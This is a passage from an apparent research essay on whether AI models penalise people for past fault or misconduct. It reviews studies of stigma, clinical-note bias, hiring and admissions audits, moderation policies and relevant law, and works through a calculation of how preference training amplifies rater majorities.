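Models can also judge people unfavourably without blaming them. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025) gave models short descriptions of people with various conditions and asked questions from an American survey on stigma, such as whether they would be willing to work closely with the person or live next door. For alcohol dependence, GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 43% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 79% of the time. Neither gave any stigmatising answers about a person with ordinary daily troubles. All the models answered that they would be unwilling to have the person with alcohol dependence marry into the family.

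That looks like a penalty for drinking, but fear or a prediction of trouble could produce the same answers. *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (Sankar, Nafar and colleagues, 2026) examined what eight models wrote before answering similar questions. The researchers, who work for the online therapy company BetterHelp, worked with clinical psychologists to define eight categories of stigma, including the belief that mental illness reflects weakness or a moral failing. None of the 49 stigmatising passages they kept for analysis fell into that category. The passages treated people as dangerous, incapable or fundamentally different, or accepted them only if they got treatment.

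Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have failed to draw out moral blame. Written reasoning can also leave out what drives an answer. Still, the pattern fits the view that much of what looks like a judgment of desert in models is a forecast. Accepting people only if they seek treatment also resembles giving larger awards to applicants who described steps towards recovery, as Lukk's models did.

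### When blame changes the help

The best evidence that blame can reduce help comes from medicine. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, wrote notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia, then inserted up to 21 phrases that expressed doubt, blame or contempt, without changing the test results or vital signs. In a neutral note, a man with cirrhosis couldn't take his medicine consistently "due to difficulties getting to the pharmacy". In the blaming version, he is "noncompliant" and the word "trouble" appears in quotation marks.

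Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then chose a treatment. For the man with cirrhosis, they could just remind him to take his medicine, or also admit him to hospital to remove excess fluid, refer him for a possible liver transplant, or do both. All nine tended to choose less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatising language. A single stigmatising sentence was enough to change their decisions, and adding more increased the effect. The wording mattered far more than the patient's race, gender or age.

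The attitude in the notes influenced what these models did, even though nobody had asked them who was to blame. Forum studies can't detect this kind of effect. It also shows a danger in having models defer to an institution. If a caseworker writes that the fired tenant "claims" to have started treatment, a model that summarises the file or recommends an award may pass on the caseworker's suspicion as if it were a fact about the tenant.

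The result reflects more than judgments of desert. Phrases expressing doubt reduced treatment more than phrases expressing blame, perhaps because there is less reason to treat pain that is in doubt. The quotation marks around "trouble" suggest that the patient is making excuses, which is relevant to whether he would follow instructions after a transplant. More intensive care also isn't always better. For sickle cell pain, the researchers gave the highest score to the largest dose of a strong opioid, but a cautious doctor might have good reasons to choose a smaller one.

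Huang and colleagues also had the models rate their attitude to each patient, with questions about respect, empathy and whether the patient was likely to exaggerate. Those ratings fell for every model and every condition, even where the treatment hardly changed, and blame lowered them more than doubt did. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model with a colder attitude gives worse help, or that a kind reply means the help is equal. Letting models reason for longer reduced the effect on treatment but didn't remove it. Asking them to rewrite the notes in neutral language first worked less well.

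None of these studies covers advice about debt or eviction. A direct test would give a chatbot matched requests from the two tenants, who would ask for help to stay housed but not for an opinion about the job. Researchers would count the reproaches in each reply and separately check whether it names the right relief programmes, explains the court deadline and includes a usable letter to the landlord. Suggesting treatment for drinking may be good advice, so it should count as a reproach only if it is worded as one.

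### Where desert enters moderation

In content moderation, the past conduct of a post's writer could matter, and so could that of the person the post attacks. Platforms' rules sometimes refer to both.

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which bans attacks on people for characteristics such as race or religion, makes an exception for "groups described as having carried out violent or sexual crimes". The policy could therefore allow an insult aimed at immigrants who have committed rape that it would ban if aimed at immigrants in general. Meta may have made the exception because it thinks violent criminals deserve less protection from abuse, or because it wants people to be able to condemn crimes without a moderator checking every word. The exception concerns groups, so it doesn't remove protection from an individual burglar. It also applies to groups that a post merely describes as criminal,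 even if no one has been convicted.

The same policy allows people to curse at a gender after a romantic break-up. This treats the speaker as less to blame because they are upset, which is close to excusing them because they were provoked. It doesn't imply that the target deserves abuse, since most members of that gender had nothing to do with the break-up.

Under Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy, repeated misconduct can help put a group on a list of entities whose glorification the company removes. According to Meta's *Our Approach To Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, people and groups can come off the list if they no longer take part in violence or hate, are not on certain United States government lists, and are not symbols that others could use to incite violence. Someone who had sincerely reformed might therefore stay on the list because admirers could still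 use their name to incite violence, a forward-looking reason that can override anything the person now deserves.

These listing rules don't cover ordinary users. A platform may give a user less leeway after three violations because the user deserves a penalty, because a fourth violation is likely, or to deter others. As with a charity's published rule, a model applying the platform's rule judges desert itself only if it goes beyond that rule. For example, it might leave up abuse of a convicted burglar that it would remove if the target had no record.

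None of the studies described above varies what the target of an abusive post has done. Sharma's results are a good reason to try it, since the models reacted more to who was on the receiving end than to whom they were judging. A paired test could cover all three questions:

| Question | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Does a conviction cost the target protection? | The target has no criminal record | The target has served a sentence for burglary |
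| Does provocation excuse an insult? | The user is replying to a polite comment | The user is replying to an equally harsh insult |
| Do repeat offenders get less leeway? | The user has no earlier violations | The user has three earlier violations |

The abusive post must be the same in both versions, so the conviction should go in the model's background information. If the word "burglar" appeared only in the second post, the model might be reacting to the accusation or to its being true.

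Auditors should run each pair twice, once with no rule about the target's past conduct and once with a rule that it doesn't matter. Suppose that without the rule, a model removes 90% of insults when the target has no record and 75% when the target is a convicted burglar. If the gap disappears with the rule, the platform can fix the problem by stating its policy in the prompt. If most of the gap remains, the model isn't following the policy.

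Even then, the reason might not be desert. A model may leave up posts about offenders because the public has an interest in knowing about crimes. To check, auditors could compare a warning, such as "he broke into three houses on our street", with an insult that conveys no information, such as "he's filth". Public safety could justify leaving up the warning, but not being more lenient about the insult.

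## Do models judge desert when they screen applicants?

Even with the rent paid, the fired tenant needs another job. The application form will have spaces for the dates of past jobs and the reasons for leaving them, so the tenant must mention the drinking or leave something out. Either way, the application will show that something went wrong, and the recruiter or model screening it will have to guess why. A poor exam grade on a college application or an eviction on an application for a flat raises the same difficulty.

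Bernard Weiner, whose theory links control to anger and sympathy, sorted the usual explanations for success and failure into effort, ability, task difficulty and luck. A student might fail a maths exam because they skipped revision, lack ability in maths, faced an unusually hard paper or fell ill that morning. Only skipping revision is plainly the student's fault. But an employer has reason to care about ability too, because it affects how well someone will do the job. A low score for a job applicant is therefore weaker evidence that a model is judging desert than a small award from a rent fund is.

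### Whose failures models put down to the person

In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) tested which of the four explanations models choose. They wrote 400 short templates covering ten areas, including education, healthcare, the workplace and law. In each template, someone succeeds or fails, for example by failing a programming class, and the model picks a cause. They then added names and identities that varied by gender, nationality, race and religion, which produced 140,000 prompts. The main comparison used Aya Expanse 8B, Qwen 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

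The researchers took the probability p that a model gave to each explanation and calculated

d = (p_effort + p_ability) − (p_difficulty + p_luck)

If a model assigns a 50% probability to low effort as the cause of a failure, 10% to low ability, 25% to a hard task and 15% to bad luck, its d is 0.2. A positive d means that the model attributes the failure more to the person than to circumstances.

When a story had only one person in it, models tended to credit people for success and attribute failure to circumstances, but they often attributed the failures of Russian, French, German, Japanese and Korean people to the people themselves. Raj and colleagues conclude that marginalised groups get less credit and more blame. That list of nationalities fits the conclusion poorly, as does their finding that models gave mostly external explanations for both White and Black men. The results are stronger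 evidence that identity changes the explanation than that the changes follow a familiar social hierarchy.

All three models attributed a person's failure at a task more strongly to that person when a second person had failed at it too. This is odd, because a second failure on the same exam, for example, makes it more likely that the exam was hard. It matters for screening because models often compare applicants side by side.

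These results don't isolate fault, because d adds effort and ability together. If the model in the example had given 10% to low effort and 50% to low ability, d would still be 0.2, although a luck egalitarian would treat a failure from low effort very differently from one caused by low ability. Raj and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their stories also never reveal the true cause, so no explanation is correct. The models also didn't have to hire or reject anyone.

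### Rewarding output or effort

In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues gave models all the facts so the models didn't have to guess. In an imaginary game show, two contestants try to lift a box together. Each has a strength from 1 to 10 and exerts a force equal to some percentage of that strength. They lift the box if their combined force is at least its weight. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini read 55 such cases and rated, from 0 to 10, how much blame or credit each contestant should get. In a second experiment, the models awarded bonuses.

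Suppose a box weighs 9. Ann has a strength of 10 and uses 40% of it, while Bob has a strength of 4 and uses all of it. Each exerts a force of 4, so the box stays on the floor. Someone who judges by output would blame them equally, but someone who judges by effort would blame only Ann, because she held back.

Another question is whether either of them could have changed the result by trying harder. Ann would have lifted the box if she had used at least half her strength. If every higher level of effort open to her, in steps of one percentage point, is equally likely, there is an 85% chance that trying harder would have worked. Bob was already using all his strength, so he couldn't have tried harder.

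When the contestants exerted equal force, all three models gave them similar blame, credit and bonuses. In earlier experiments with the same cases, people blamed contestants like Ann more and gave contestants like Bob more credit and larger bonuses. The table shows the correlation between each set of judgments and the rule that fitted it best.

| Judgments | Best-fitting rule | Team failed | Team succeeded |
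|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, blame and credit | Output | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| People, blame and credit | Effort, plus whether anyone could have changed the result | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4, bonuses | Output | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| People, bonuses | Effort | 0.98 | 0.97 |

GPT-4's ratings for credit still correlated at 0.90 with people's, since contestants who try harder usually lift more. A company that wanted its model to match the public's judgments could see that figure and miss that the model was using a different standard.

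Cohen would object to rewarding Ann as much as Bob, because people don't choose how strong they are. Brouwer and Mulligan would object less, because they base economic desert on contribution. An employer might also prefer output for forward-looking reasons, although Xiang and colleagues point out that people who are willing to work hard tend to improve. All three models are old, so newer ones may weigh effort differently.

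### What happens when an application mentions hardship

The most detailed numbers on such cues come from college admissions. For *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) created 30,000 fictional applicants whose grades, test scores and family circumstances followed real American patterns. Four small open models then admitted or rejected them at 60 colleges. Some profiles showed that the applicant qualified for a low-income fee waiver or was the first in the family to go to college.

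Both facts helped, even among applicants with similar academic records. When the prompt included the college's acceptance rate, a fee waiver multiplied the odds of admission by 1.59 for Qwen, 2.42 for Mistral and 4.15 for Gemma. (Llama rejected almost everyone in this test.) By those figures, a waiver would raise a 20% chance of admission to about 28%, 38% and 51%, respectively. In Gemma's decisions, a waiver raised the odds more than moving up a fifth of the academic ranking did.

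Although the models favoured applicants with fee waivers, they also slightly favoured private-school applicants over public-school ones, and each step up through five bands of neighbourhood income raised the odds of admission by 3% to 8%. An auditor could therefore conclude that the models made up for disadvantage or added to it, depending on which of these markers the audit tested.

The preference for applicants with fee waivers could be a judgment about effort, since reaching the same grade from a worse starting point suggests, as Roemer's method assumes, that a student tried harder. The models could equally be predicting that these students will improve more at college, or imitating American admissions policies that tell staff to consider an applicant's background. Asking the models for a short justification doesn't show which explanation is right. Nghiem and colleagues write in their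 summary that giving reasons amplified the preference for poorer applicants, but their estimates for fee waivers and first-generation status generally became weaker.

### Illness, caring and career gaps

Models often penalise applicants for disability or illness. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found this penalty for disabled candidates in tests of 29 models across 177 occupations. Researchers at the University of Washington (2024) had GPT-4 rank CVs that mentioned a disability against a control CV. When told to avoid bias against disabled people, it put the CV with the disability first in 37 of 60 trials. For depression, it did so in only two of ten, the same as before the instruction. Few people think that depression is the sufferer's fault, so fear about performance or stigma explains that result better than a judgment about desert does.

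Caring for a child or relative is more clearly a choice, though people often have no decent alternative. NYU's *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring* reports that mentioning time away for parental duties skewed how 2023 versions of ChatGPT and Claude matched résumés to types of job, but did not affect Google's Bard. Human employers are not a safe standard for judging the models, because former carers often face discrimination when they return to work, according to *Couldn't Care Less?* (D'hert, El Haj and Baert, 2025).

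In *BiasLab* (2026), all ten models leaned towards the view that candidates with career gaps perform as well as those without. The models were agreeing or disagreeing with a general statement, not choosing between candidates, so a model could endorse the statement and still mark down an applicant whose gap followed a dismissal.

### Dismissals, convictions and evictions

Dismissals, convictions and evictions raise the question of fault much more directly, but some of the largest recent tests hold them constant. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), the two people in each comparison have identical qualifications, including any past evictions or convictions. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) had 18 models rate applicants for credit, jobs and rental housing, but none of the rental applicants had an eviction on record. This design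 is right for measuring the effects of race and gender, but it doesn't show how much an eviction would have hurt an applicant's chances.

An eviction filing shows only that a landlord sued. The tenant may have won, paid up or moved out before any order, and the record usually omits the cause. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), an American campaign group, also argues that criminal records predict poorly whether someone will be a good tenant. If it is right, a landlord whose model marks down everyone with a conviction has little predictive reason to do so, and the penalty starts to look like further punishment.

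### Separating fault from expected performance

As with the rent letters, an auditor has to vary the applicant's fault while keeping the evidence about the future the same, and has to make a separate comparison for each cue.

| Cue | What might suggest fault | What it might predict | A fairer comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap for illness | Drinking caused the illness | More absences | The same gap and medical clearance, with an infection as the cause |
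| Gap for caring | The applicant turned down affordable care | Rusty skills | The same gap and recent training, with no other care available |
| Dismissal | The applicant missed shifts through drinking | Poor attendance | The same missed shifts and the same perfect attendance since, with a cancelled bus route as the cause |
| Conviction or time in prison | The applicant planned the crime | Another offence | The same offence, sentence and work record since, committed under threats |
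| Eviction | The tenant gambled the rent | Missed payments | The same debt and two years of prompt payment since, with a factory closure as the cause |
| Deprived school | The student rarely studied | Weak preparation | The same grade and entrance-test score, with poor teaching as the cause |

The comparisons are still imperfect. A model may predict that a gambler will relapse after two good years, and replacing a bus route is easier than breaking a drinking habit. The auditor should therefore check the model's forecasts here too.

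A method from research on discrimination can then divide the penalty into parts. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) split the effect of race or gender on a résumé's score into a part that runs through education and experience, which an employer may be able to justify, and a part that runs through names and addresses, which are proxies for race or gender. For the fired tenant, the justifiable part would run through expected attendance.

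Suppose a model scores the laid-off applicant 80 out of 100 and the fired applicant 62. When the fired applicant's references also show attendance as good as the laid-off applicant's, the score rises to 73:

total penalty (80 − 62 = 18) = through expected attendance (73 − 62 = 11) + remainder (80 − 73 = 7)

The 7 points are an upper estimate of desert only if the model treats the references as accurate and the auditor has found every other legitimate path. For example, the 7 points would also include any effect of worry about how colleagues would react. Someone who defends neutrality and forbids using past fault even as evidence would also object to the 11 points.

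*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of résumés in which one candidate has all the other's relevant qualifications and some extra ones, so there is a correct choice. Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly 96% of the time. An auditor could adapt this method to measure the penalty for having been fired in terms an employer would recognise, by giving the fired applicant extra qualifications one at a time until the model preferred that applicant to the laid-off one. If this took three extra certificates without proof of good attendance, but only one when references proved it, about two certificates' worth of the penalty would come from the model's forecast of attendance.

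Their definition of a correct choice requires sorting every fact as relevant or irrelevant, and a dismissal for drinking is hard to sort. The missed shifts are relevant to the job. Whether the tenant was to blame for them is relevant only so far as it changes the forecast, unless the employer thinks jobs should go to people who deserve them.

The form of the answer matters here too. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026, *Can AI Judge You?*) tested six ways of asking four models to assess 210 résumés, and found that numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did. A test that recorded only who passed could miss the 7 points.

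### Fair treatment of names says little about fault

Most audits of hiring vary the applicant's name, and the bias they find has changed in newer models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave 14 models pairs of applications for about 6,000 real American jobs. The applications in each pair had identical education and work history, but names that suggested different races. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points, more than the 1.6 points found in a large field experiment with human employers. The 13 newer models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black-sounding names by at most 3.01 points. GPT-5.4 mini showed no clear gap by race or gender.

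The audit used identical work histories, so it could not detect a penalty for fault like the one in Lukk's test, where models usually treated people differently based on cause but not name.

Even tests that involve blame can miss a penalty for fault. The Manhattan Institute (2026), a conservative American think tank, had models choose whom to lay off, whom to evict and whom to blame for a failed project. The models generally chose men and women at close to equal rates. That is reassuring about gender, but it doesn't show how much worse a model treats the fired tenant once it has assigned blame.

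### What the law permits

The European Union's AI Act bans some social scoring by governments and companies. The ban covers systems that evaluate people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to either of two kinds of bad treatment. The first is penalising people in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, such as refusing a tenant a flat because of their old social media posts about drinking. The second is treatment that is unjustified, or disproportionate to the behaviour or its gravity.

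This test of proportion resembles the view that people should bear only the consequences they deserve. Under the test, a model may mark someone down for a record of missed rent, but a single late payment shouldn't shut them out of housing for years. A proportionate penalty for past conduct can be lawful, so the ban doesn't require neutrality about desert. The ban may also not cover a model that reads one application once, because it applies only to systems that evaluate people over time. That limit is harder to apply when the application covers ten years of someone's life.

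Recruitment systems outside the ban still count as high-risk under the Act. Gao and colleagues note that this means conformity assessments and continuing monitoring. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

American law mostly deals with fault indirectly. The Civil Rights Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and doesn't mention people who have been fired or convicted. But a rule that rejects them can be unlawful if it excludes a much larger share of one racial group than of others and the employer can't show that the job requires it. An employer can therefore best defend the rule by predicting how applicants would perform, and can't defend it by arguing that someone with a conviction doesn't deserve the job.

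About a third of American adults have some kind of criminal record that could appear in a background check, according to Granik and Kulow (2026), in *Criminal Justice and Employment Discrimination*. Many states and cities have fair-chance laws, which typically make employers wait until later in the hiring process to ask about a record. A model could weaken that protection by guessing from a three-year gap in an applicant's work history that the applicant had been in prison. Granik and Kulow also report that 60% of people released from incarceration are still unemployed a year later, and that having a job makes reoffending less likely. Society gains if somebody hires these applicants, but each employer may prefer that another employer take the risk, so the forward-looking reasons conflict.

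New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools, but the audits compare results by sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool could pass while marking down everyone who had been fired. The fired tenant may have more protection under the Americans with Disabilities Act, which can cover people with alcohol dependence but lets employers hold them to the same attendance standards as everyone else. An employer may therefore reject the tenant over the missed shifts but not simply for having the condition, and no one can tell from the score of 62 alone which of the two lowered it.

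## Does training on human feedback create or remove these judgments?

We also can't tell from the fired applicant's low score where the penalty came from. The model may have learned it from its pretraining text or later from people who rated its answers. In theory, training on human feedback can strengthen a desert judgment, remove it or leave it unchanged, depending on what most raters prefer and whether their comparisons involve fault at all. The closest evidence is about hiring, where post-training made models respond far more strongly to applicants' gender, race and disability.

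### Before anyone rates an answer

If the stories a base model learns from usually blame drinkers for losing their homes, the model will tend to continue a new story the same way. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) describes how racial prejudice enters models by this route. The web pages that developers collect include parodies of how some Black Americans speak. Developers remove much of the open racism, which people recognise, but Hofmann and colleagues knew of no measures against the subtler kind. Subtle blame directed at poor people may get past filters too. A filter could remove a rant about scroungers but keep a news report that mentions a tenant's drinking and leaves out the rent increase.

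The next stage trains the model on example answers, and in principle the model learns to reproduce the proportions of judgments in those answers. Suppose the laid-off tenant gets more money in 60% of the examples and the two tenants get equal shares in the rest. If nothing else in the letters explains the difference, the model that predicts the examples best will favour the laid-off tenant 60% of the time.

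### How raters' preferences change a model

Raters' comparisons work differently. Suppose the rent fund's model writes two replies to the same request. Reply A gives the laid-off tenant $700 and the fired tenant $300, and reply B gives them $500 each. Sixty percent of raters prefer A.

To turn such choices into a score, r, for each reply, the reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

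P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Only the gap between the scores matters, and it equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A:

r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

When developers adjust the assistant to earn higher scores, they also penalise it for drifting from the model they started with, because a model that pursues the score alone tends to find strange replies that the reward model overrates. Write p₀ for the probability of reply A before this stage, p for the probability afterwards, and β for the weight of the penalty. If A and B are the only possible replies, training tries to maximise

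p·r_A + (1 − p)·r_B − β[p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

The expression in square brackets is zero when p equals p₀ and grows as the two move apart. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives the best value of p:

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

So the new odds of reply A are the old odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the raters and the penalty. (With many possible replies, each one's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β).) If the model began at 50:50, its old odds were 1. With a penalty weight of 1, the new odds are 1.5, or 60:40. With a weight of 0.1, they are 1.5 to the tenth power, which is about 58 to 1, or about 98:2.

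| Raters who prefer the unequal split | Model's final rate, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

With a weak penalty, training turns a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model. This should trouble anyone who wants models to follow the public, because the preference of the 40% who favored equal shares almost disappears from the model's choices. Training can also remove a desert judgment in the same way. If only 40% of raters prefer the unequal split, a model that used to choose it half the time ends up choosing it 2% of the time. When raters are evenly divided, training leaves the model's earlier judgments unchanged.

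The result also depends on how often the model favoured the laid-off tenant to begin with. A model that started at only 10% would rise to 14% with a weight of 1 and to about 86% with a weight of 0.1.

When the tenants talk to a chatbot separately, raters can produce unequal treatment without seeing it. A rater compares two replies to the fired tenant, or two replies to the laid-off tenant, but never one tenant's reply with the other's. Suppose 50% of raters prefer the reply with a remark about personal choices when the user was fired for drinking, and 30% prefer it when the user was laid off. If the model starts out making the remark half the time and is trained with β at 0.5, it ends up making the remark to 50% of fired tenants and 16% of laid-off ones. Training has widened a gap of 20 percentage points among raters to 34 in the model.

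These figures assume that the reward model learns the 60% accurately, that training runs until it reaches the best value of p, and that the two replies differ only in how they split the money. Real training meets these assumptions only roughly. If reply A is also better written, for example, part of its lead comes from the writing, but training will still make the unequal split more common. The Bradley-Terry model also gives each reply a single score, so it can't distinguish a population in which everyone leans slightly towards A from one in which 60% are sure of A and 40% think it cruel.

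### What post-training did to hiring decisions

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 20 post-trained models and nine base models. For each of 177 occupations, they invented 100 candidates and made eight versions of each one's résumé, each stating a different combination of gender, race (Black or White) and disability. Each model then chose between 400 pairs of candidates per occupation, or 70,800 pairs in total. Since the candidates in a pair differed in both qualifications and identity, the researchers could estimate how much each affected the choice.

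They could match ten of the post-trained models with a base version. In those pairs, post-training increased the advantage for women by 396% and the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and it made the penalty for disability 152% larger. The percentages are so high partly because the base models started close to zero. The published changes imply roughly the following effects on how often a model picks a candidate, compared with an otherwise identical one:

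| | Base models | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 3% more often | 13% more often |
| Black candidates, compared with White | 2% more often | 10% more often |
| Disabled candidates, compared with non-disabled | 3% less often | 8% less often |

Qualifications hardly affected the base models' choices either. Post-training increased the weight of every qualification by 235% to 352%, more than it increased the disability penalty. It therefore reduced the number of extra years of education a disabled candidate would need to make up for the penalty. The effects of gender and race, however, grew somewhat more than those of qualifications. The headline figures may therefore largely show that post-training taught the models to choose between candidates at all, and so made them more sensitive to nearly everything in the résumé.

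Human employers are still much harsher on disabled applicants than the post-trained models are. In the field experiments that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, employers gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses, while the average penalty across all the post-trained models was about 6%.

When a résumé listed no work experience, post-training introduced an extra penalty for women, Black candidates and disabled candidates. The models seem to have defaulted to lower expectations of these groups when evidence was missing. This is especially relevant to requests for aid, because a letter to the rent fund might similarly leave out why a job ended.

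To find out why disability fared worst, the researchers examined training data from Olmo 3, the only model family in the study whose training data is fully open. They looked at 110,295 example conversations about safety, about 5% of Olmo 3's collection of example answers. Disability came up in 4.6% of them, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. Examples that dealt with how people see or treat disabled people were 22% rarer than the equivalent for gender and 33% rarer than for race. Examples that argued for disabled people's equal standing were 34% rarer than the equivalent for gender and 40% rarer than for race.

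This result fits the idea that models learn to favour the groups their training examples defend, but it is weak evidence that the examples cause the favouritism. The study compares three groups in one dataset, and nobody retrained the model with more examples about disability to see whether the penalty shrank. The dataset also consists of example answers, not raters' comparisons. Comparing a base model with a finished one measures the combined effect of every later training stage, so the study doesn't show how much human feedback contributed.

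The study by Wang and colleagues applies to the two tenants only by analogy, because it varied who the candidates were, not what they had done. People widely agree that an employer should ignore race, and developers write training examples accordingly. There is no such agreement about fault, so post-training might make models treat "fired for drinking" as one more relevant fact, as it did with education, or it might teach them to make allowances. Anyone could start to investigate this by searching Olmo 3's open data for examples about people who were fired, evicted or addicted, and counting how many defend them and how many blame them.

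### Training on people's decisions about kidneys

*Who Gets the Kidney?* is closer to the subject, because the researchers varied the patients' drinking, among other facts, and trained some models on real human decisions. They first compared nine models, most now well out of date, with people who had faced the same choices between two patients.

In the simplest choices, patients differed in age, how much they drank before their diagnosis, and how many dependants they had. Like most people, the models generally favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. They were less reliable about dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer. The models were also far more uniform than people, who went against the majority's choice 17% of the time, compared with between 0.2% and 6% for the models.

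Harder choices set these facts against each other. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. People tended to put age first, choosing a young heavy drinker over an old light drinker with the same health. Many models chose the old light drinker. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B picked the light drinker every time, whatever the patients' ages and health. A luck egalitarian who thinks responsibility is one consideration among several would find that far too rigid.

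Drinking doesn't measure desert alone here, because someone who has five drinks a day may also damage a new kidney. In cases that divide people, models often didn't let drinking or dependent children outweigh the number of serious crimes a patient had committed, even where people were willing to. That result is harder to explain by the patient's prospects, since a criminal record has no obvious bearing on how long a kidney will last.

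The researchers then let respondents flip a coin. People did so in most scenarios, but models hardly ever did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference to most models. The newer models in Hosseini and colleagues' kidney study usually chose at random, which might be a result of better post-training. But Hosseini and colleagues also told the models that the patients had equal prospects, so comparing the two studies can't show what training changed.

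The researchers trained four small open models on the first 30 decisions from each of 132 people, 3,960 in all, and then had the models predict each person's remaining ten. The table shows how often the predictions were right.

| | Must choose a patient: before training | After | May flip a coin: before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
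| Qwen 3 14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |

Before this training, the four models chose the lighter drinker significantly less often than people did, and afterwards about as often. A few thousand human decisions were enough to strengthen the models' penalty for drinking, though no example stated a principle about what drinkers deserve. The models may not have learned much beyond how heavily people weigh each fact. A simple decision tree, a program that sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, was right 78% of the time when it had to choose a patient and 64% when it could flip a coin instead.

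Training also taught the models to flip coins, which none of the four had done before, but it didn't teach them when to. More than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. A charity that checked only the overall rate of coin flips could wrongly conclude that its model flipped coins in the same cases as the public.

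This experiment used example decisions, so the amplification in the Bradley-Terry calculation doesn't apply to it. If developers had instead collected comparisons from the same 132 people and trained with a weak penalty, the model's preference for lighter drinkers might have become stronger than theirs.

### Attitudes that raters don't see

Feedback can also change what a model says about a group without changing how it treats the group's members. Hofmann and colleagues found an early case by comparing GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with it. Both models are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers asked the models about African Americans directly, and separately showed them tweets in African American English without mentioning race. They scored each model's attitude using people's ratings, from −2 (very negative)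 to 2 (very positive), of the adjectives the model was most likely to apply.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans, named directly | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Writers of African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The stated attitude became much more favourable, while the change in the hidden one was too small to be statistically significant, so the gap between them grew from about 0.9 to 2.1. When race was explicit, the top adjectives went from "aggressive" and "loud" to "brilliant" and "passionate". For writers of African American English, "lazy" and "dirty" were among the top five both before and after the training. The researchers also set up imaginary trials in which the only evidence was the defendant's statement. They left out one family of models, T5, because its vocabulary lacked the words "acquitted" and "convicted". The other models convicted 68.7% of the time when the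 statement was in African American English, compared with 62.1% when it was in standard American English.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that feedback teaches models to conceal racism. But the same results could occur if raters marked down insulting statements about Black people and never had to compare judgments of people who write in a certain dialect. The reward model would then have learned little about how to score those judgments, and the old associations would have survived. The two models may also have differed in more than human feedback, so comparing them may not isolate its effect.

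A follow-up suggests that hidden associations of this kind persist in newer models. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, gave ten open models 260 statements, each in four varieties of English, and asked what sort of tenant, neighbour or roommate the speaker would be. The models associated prospective tenants who spoke African American English more strongly with "unstable" and "irresponsible" than those who said the same thing in standard American English. For speakers of Nigerian Pidgin, the words "corrupt" and "lazy" each became about 67% more likely.

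Those words are close to accusations of fault, but the average effects were small, between 1.03 and 1.51 times the differences that appeared when the researchers swapped trivial facts, such as whether someone liked red or blue. For Nigerian Pidgin, opposites such as "loud" and "quiet" both rose, which looks more like confusion than a stereotype. Abdullah and Orji deliberately didn't compare base and post-trained models, so they didn't retest the claim that feedback widens the gap.

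If the same thing happens with desert, a model might write that nobody deserves to lose their home and still give the fired tenant less. In Lukk's test, splits were equal across names but unequal across causes, which would fit that pattern. In Hosseini and colleagues' kidney stories, however, models openly held the patient responsible but usually did not penalise them, and extended reasoning widened this gap between judgment and allocation. In both cases, a model's statements about fault are a poor guide to its decisions, but they suggest too small a penalty in the first case and too large a one in the second.

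### What developers' written rules ask for

Written rules can affect these judgments by changing which replies win the comparisons. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its rules for Claude to generate training data and to rank responses. The company admits in *Claude's new constitution* that the model's answers may not always match the constitution.

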